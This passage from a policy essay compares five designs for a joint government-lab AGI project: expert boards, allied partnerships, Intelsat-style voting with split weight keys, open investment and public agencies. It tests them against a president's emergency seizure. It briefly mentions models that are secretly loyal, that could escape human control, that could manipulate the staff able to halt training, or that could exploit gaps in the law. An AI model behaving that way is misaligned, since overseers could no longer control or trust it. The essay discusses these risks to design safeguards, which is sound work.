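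For the United States in late 2026, Thierer's fear seems more justified than Ackerman's. Several labs had competitive models, none could ignore the law, and officials had already taken two of the best models away from the public. Ackerman's fear would become more persuasive if one company pulled well ahead and could ignore a court order.

### When fusion spreads power, and when it joins it up

Fusion spreads power when a company would otherwise decide alone. If a lab's chief executive can release a dangerous model or train it to be secretly loyal, an official with the right to inspect and refuse provides a check. But the company also has to keep the right to refuse the official and tell a judge or a congressional committee why, because otherwise the official decides alone instead of the executive.

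Fusion concentrates power when the company and the state were previously limiting each other. A private lab might be able to identify every critic of the government, but only the government can arrest them. Without a model like the lab's, the government has to find its critics first. A merged project could do both. The table's fourth column therefore matters more here than its counts. Even if a merger adds one veto, it may make the remaining veto holders so much more capable that everyone else is less safe whenever those holders agree.

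A lab and the security services might often agree, since shared secrets give each a reason to protect the other. G42 is the extreme case, because the same man leads both the company and the security services it might refuse.

Several labs with separate ties to the state are less dangerous than a single project, even though the president may need only one of them to cooperate. The other labs would still have models good enough to detect what the first had done, and a later government could work with them instead. A merger would remove that protection, which would be hard to restore once one project had all the chips and most of the researchers.

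## Ways to build a joint project that keep power divided

Several competing labs are probably a better safeguard than any set of rules for a single project. A frightened government might start a single project anyway, so the design of such a project still matters. One of the five proposals below puts a board of experts inside a government project, and the other four share control among allies, investors or public bodies.

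### An expert board inside a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how the US government could more safely bring AGI development under its direct control, without taking a position on whether it should. Her main proposal is a civilian board of technical experts with binding powers from Congress. Developers would have to give the board a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. They would submit one before and after the main stage of training, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it access to more systems or data. Each step would need approval from a supermajority of the board.

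Stopping a training run would be much easier than starting one. Any member of the technical staff could halt one by telling a designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, so the model couldn't manipulate them. The staff member would then have to justify the pause, perhaps within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from someone more senior. The president could also order a halt.

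As far as possible, the board would judge only technical safety. It could stop a model that might escape human control, but other officials would decide how to use a safe model against a foreign rival. Hastings-Woodhouse treats concentration of power as outside her paper's scope, though she wants the project to plan for a coup attempt by its own members.

A president could capture a joint project by appointing and dismissing members of its board. One proposed model for choosing the board is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and President Trump dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. If a five-member board needs four votes to approve a training run, two objectors can block it. But if the president dismisses both and the required majority is based only on sitting members, the remaining three can approve the run unanimously.

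### An alliance that Washington leads

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that the United States, its democratic allies and private companies form a partnership and expand it in five phases. The partners would first agree on funding and a site, then train one frontier model as a pilot. If the pilot goes well, they would pay for a larger computing cluster with each new generation of chips. They would then absorb the remaining private and national projects by giving the partnership first claim on the best chips. In the last phase, they would negotiate monitoring agreements with adversaries.

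The partners would share the costs and benefits, but the US government would make the decisions after consulting the others. The computers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. Spreading a training run over several countries would give the allies more physical control but slow the training. In one experiment, a small model took roughly twice as long to train that way.

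The main protection for allies and companies is that they could leave. That threat would weaken as the project succeeded, because a company that left after the fourth phase would struggle to get the best chips or find another frontier project to join. The Netherlands and Japan would keep more bargaining power, since the project would need their chip-making equipment. The project might also send copies of finished models to licensed bodies in each country. A president who captured the project couldn't easily take those copies back, though each copy would be another target for thieves.

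### Votes and keys modelled on Intelsat

Intelsat was the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how it kept the United States in charge while giving its allies some power. Under the interim agreement of 1964, the United States started with 60.1% of the votes and its share could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5% from other members, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, this fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it indefinitely. A permanent agreement capped the American share at 40% from 1973.

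The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote that report with Rose Hadshar, adapts the scheme in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The project would own its models and hire one or more labs to build them. Members would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project.

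The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders would hold 15% between them. Countries that follow the rules would get another 10%, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what limits to put on its values, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

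MacAskill's summary requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, but his draft treaty omits this rule. Without it, the allies could lose their say. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23%, and nonvoting shares didn't count toward the total, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or about 68%, which would let it pass any major decision by itself. A government that copied the draft would therefore lose the main legal check on Washington.

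MacAskill proposes other safeguards besides votes. Half the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. The founding countries would also split control of the encrypted weights, so that at least six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them.

He suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. In its simplest form, the secret is a number marking where a line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person gets one other point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through any single point, so one person's point reveals nothing about the secret, but any two points determine the line and therefore the number. To require six people, the method replaces the line with a polynomial of degree five. The secret would probably be a short key that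 unlocks the weights, because the weights themselves are enormous.

A US president would still be in the best position to capture the project, since American votes would decide its day-to-day business. MacAskill admits in a footnote to Forethought's newsletter version that the United States might not accept the switches. In his weaker alternative, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those. He has become more hesitant about an international project since first writing the plan, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may do more to keep AI under control.

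### A company that the world can invest in

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) prefers companies to a new international body because property and company law already exist and investors trust them. People and governments anywhere could buy shares in one or more AGI companies, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any single country. Bostrom describes "a kind of dual veto", in which the host government could block a dangerous product or halt development, and the company could decline to build what the government wanted.

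Shareholders' voting power need not be proportional to their share of the profit. In his illustration, each ordinary share has one vote and each special share, which might go to founders and other key parties, has 1,000. Someone with 1,000 special shares could then outvote 900,000 people with one ordinary share each. The founders could therefore take control of the company while most of the profit went to others.

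The host government would promise not to nationalize the company. To make that promise harder to break, the company could keep some weights and data centres abroad and give foreign governments a way to stop its US data centres. For example, nine countries could each hold a secret key for signing regular messages to the US data centres, which would run only while they received valid messages from at least four countries. If any six countries stopped sending messages, the data centres would shut down.

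These protections would also protect a company whose own executives had become the danger. And Bostrom accepts that very fast progress might require government officials inside the company or even a formal partnership, and then his model could become a merger of company and state.

### Labs as public agencies

Schneier and Sanders's plan to turn OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies would put the labs under public ownership but includes few rules for governing them. It doesn't specify who would appoint the agencies' heads, hold the model weights or be able to veto a use of the models. Congress could limit training by weighing its cost against its public benefit. Staff would earn civil service pay, which might drive many of the best researchers away.

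If the president appointed those heads, as is usual for federal agencies, he could fairly easily take control of the research side. The data centres' local owners would be harder to control, provided the law let them refuse to run federal jobs. Schneier and Sanders also want the most important models to be open. If that means publishing the weights, a president couldn't monopolise the models, but criminals could also get them.

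| | Expert board | Allied partnership | Intelsat model | Open investment | Public agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses what to train? | Project leaders, if the board agrees | US government, after consulting partners | US majority, within a safety policy that needs two-thirds | Company, unless the host government stops it | Agency, under Congress |
| Who holds the weights? | The project | The project, perhaps with copies in member countries | Nine founders, six of whom must agree to unlock them | Company, perhaps partly abroad | Not specified |
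| Who decides on release? | Project leaders, though the board can block it | US government | Two-thirds of votes and of founders | Company, unless the host government blocks it | Agency |
| Who decides permitted uses? | Mostly officials outside the board | US government | Two-thirds for limits on the model's values, US majority for much else | Company, within each country's laws | Agency, under Congress |
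| Who appoints the leaders? | Not specified for the project, while the president nominates the board | Not specified | Founders choose the lab, which has its own leaders | Shareholders, through the company's board | Not specified |
| Can either side leave? | Not specified | Partners can, at a growing cost | Not specified | Investors can sell, but the company can't easily leave its host | No separate company remains |

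### What the proposals share and lack

None of the five proposals requires a second branch of government to approve a particular use of the model. Congress would create Hastings-Woodhouse's board, but neither Congress nor a judge would have to agree before officials used the model on people inside the United States. A law could require a judge's warrant for that, as the law already does for most wiretaps. The proposal for an allied partnership includes a call for strong oversight by Congress and the courts, but no details of how they would get access.

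Congress would learn the most under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, which includes a special inspector general with technical staff. If the project were a defence contract, existing law would also require reports to Congress twice a year. But the plan's auditors would work inside the project, and the White House Accord's outside auditors answer to the companies that choose and pay them. Auditors would be more independent if Congress chose them and the project couldn't end their contracts.

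She proposes giving staff who disagree with a decision a panel from outside their chain of command and a representative who can speak for them without naming them. Federal law already protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Such a danger is hard to prove when nobody has seen the risk before, so she suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. The same protection would need to cover people who report illegal orders, because even a perfectly safe model can carry out an illegal order.

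No proposal gives Congress, the courts and the states their own access to a model as good as the president's. The allied partnership comes closest, but its licensed copies would go to bodies in foreign countries.

MacAskill's draft treaty addresses whom the AI should obey. It would take two-thirds of the votes to change the limits on the AI's values, which should prevent it from being loyal to any one person or country. Publishing those limits would let outsiders test whether the AI follows them. But requiring the AI to obey the law isn't enough, as LawAI accepts, because laws have gaps and a clever AI would be good at finding them.

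### A president's emergency order

The Intelsat model is the best one to test against a hard case, because it combines votes with physical controls in several countries. Suppose a president announces that a foreign attack is hours away. The project's American head agrees to his order to deploy a new model without a vote, remove the limits on whom it obeys, and use it to watch political opponents as suspected collaborators.

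The voting rules wouldn't stop them, because the computers can run a program without a lawful vote. The other founders could object that the order broke the treaty, and a court might agree weeks later.

The split key would protect the weights while they were encrypted. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence closely with the United States and might cooperate, but that makes only five founders, so the president would also need at least one of Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. A model running in an American data centre is much less secure, because a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to use them. Special chips can make the weights harder to copy, but a government with the building, the engineers and enough time would probably succeed. This is a serious weakness, since the project would want to keep its best model running most of the time.

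How well a shutdown switch works depends on its design. If foreign leaders have to send a stop command, soldiers can cut the cable first. Under Bostrom's design, the computers need regular messages to keep running, so cutting the cable would stop them too. American engineers could eventually replace the parts that check the messages, so the switch would only delay them. Even then, the president couldn't use the computers abroad without invading or persuading their hosts. Under MacAskill's weaker alternative, the other founders could destroy their own chips, but the American ones would keep running.

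Hastings-Woodhouse's safeguards would mostly fail if the project's head decided to break the rules. The head could overrule a technician who called a halt, and the dissent panel would also be inside the project. Limits trained into the model would last only until someone with the weights retrained it. A warning to Congress or an allied government would be more useful, because the head couldn't take the information back. Foreign leaders with a switch also need such warnings to know when to use it.

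Even then, the allied governments might choose not to act. Forethought argues that if one government in a coalition became more authoritarian, the others could oppose it. But allies who feared the same attack might hand over their keys quickly and ask few questions about the president's domestic opponents. If the attack were real, a foreign veto could also delay the country's defence. Requiring several countries to agree on a shutdown reduces the danger that one of them will order it in a panic or under threat, but also makes it harder to stop a president in time.

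### A government in a hurry

The practical objection is that a government in a race would adopt none of this. The June export controls took effect within hours, whereas Intelsat's interim agreement was reached about two years after Congress told the United States to work with other countries on a satellite system. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that following her safety rules would delay AGI until the science improves, and a president trying to beat China would want to avoid that delay.

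MacAskill proposes working out the details beforehand, in case a shock changes what politicians will accept. That could help with Congress too, because Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* suggests that a major AI incident might force it to act. Allies could also demand some control in return for their help. Bostrom's plan needs the least preparation, since people can already buy shares in several companies that build or supply frontier AI.

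Congress could pass a law to protect whistleblowers within weeks if it wanted to, but the physical controls that would be most effective against a determined president would take much longer. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate of about 18 months just to develop prototypes of chips that block forbidden work. If a project started without such controls, adding them later would probably require the consent of the president they were meant to restrain.
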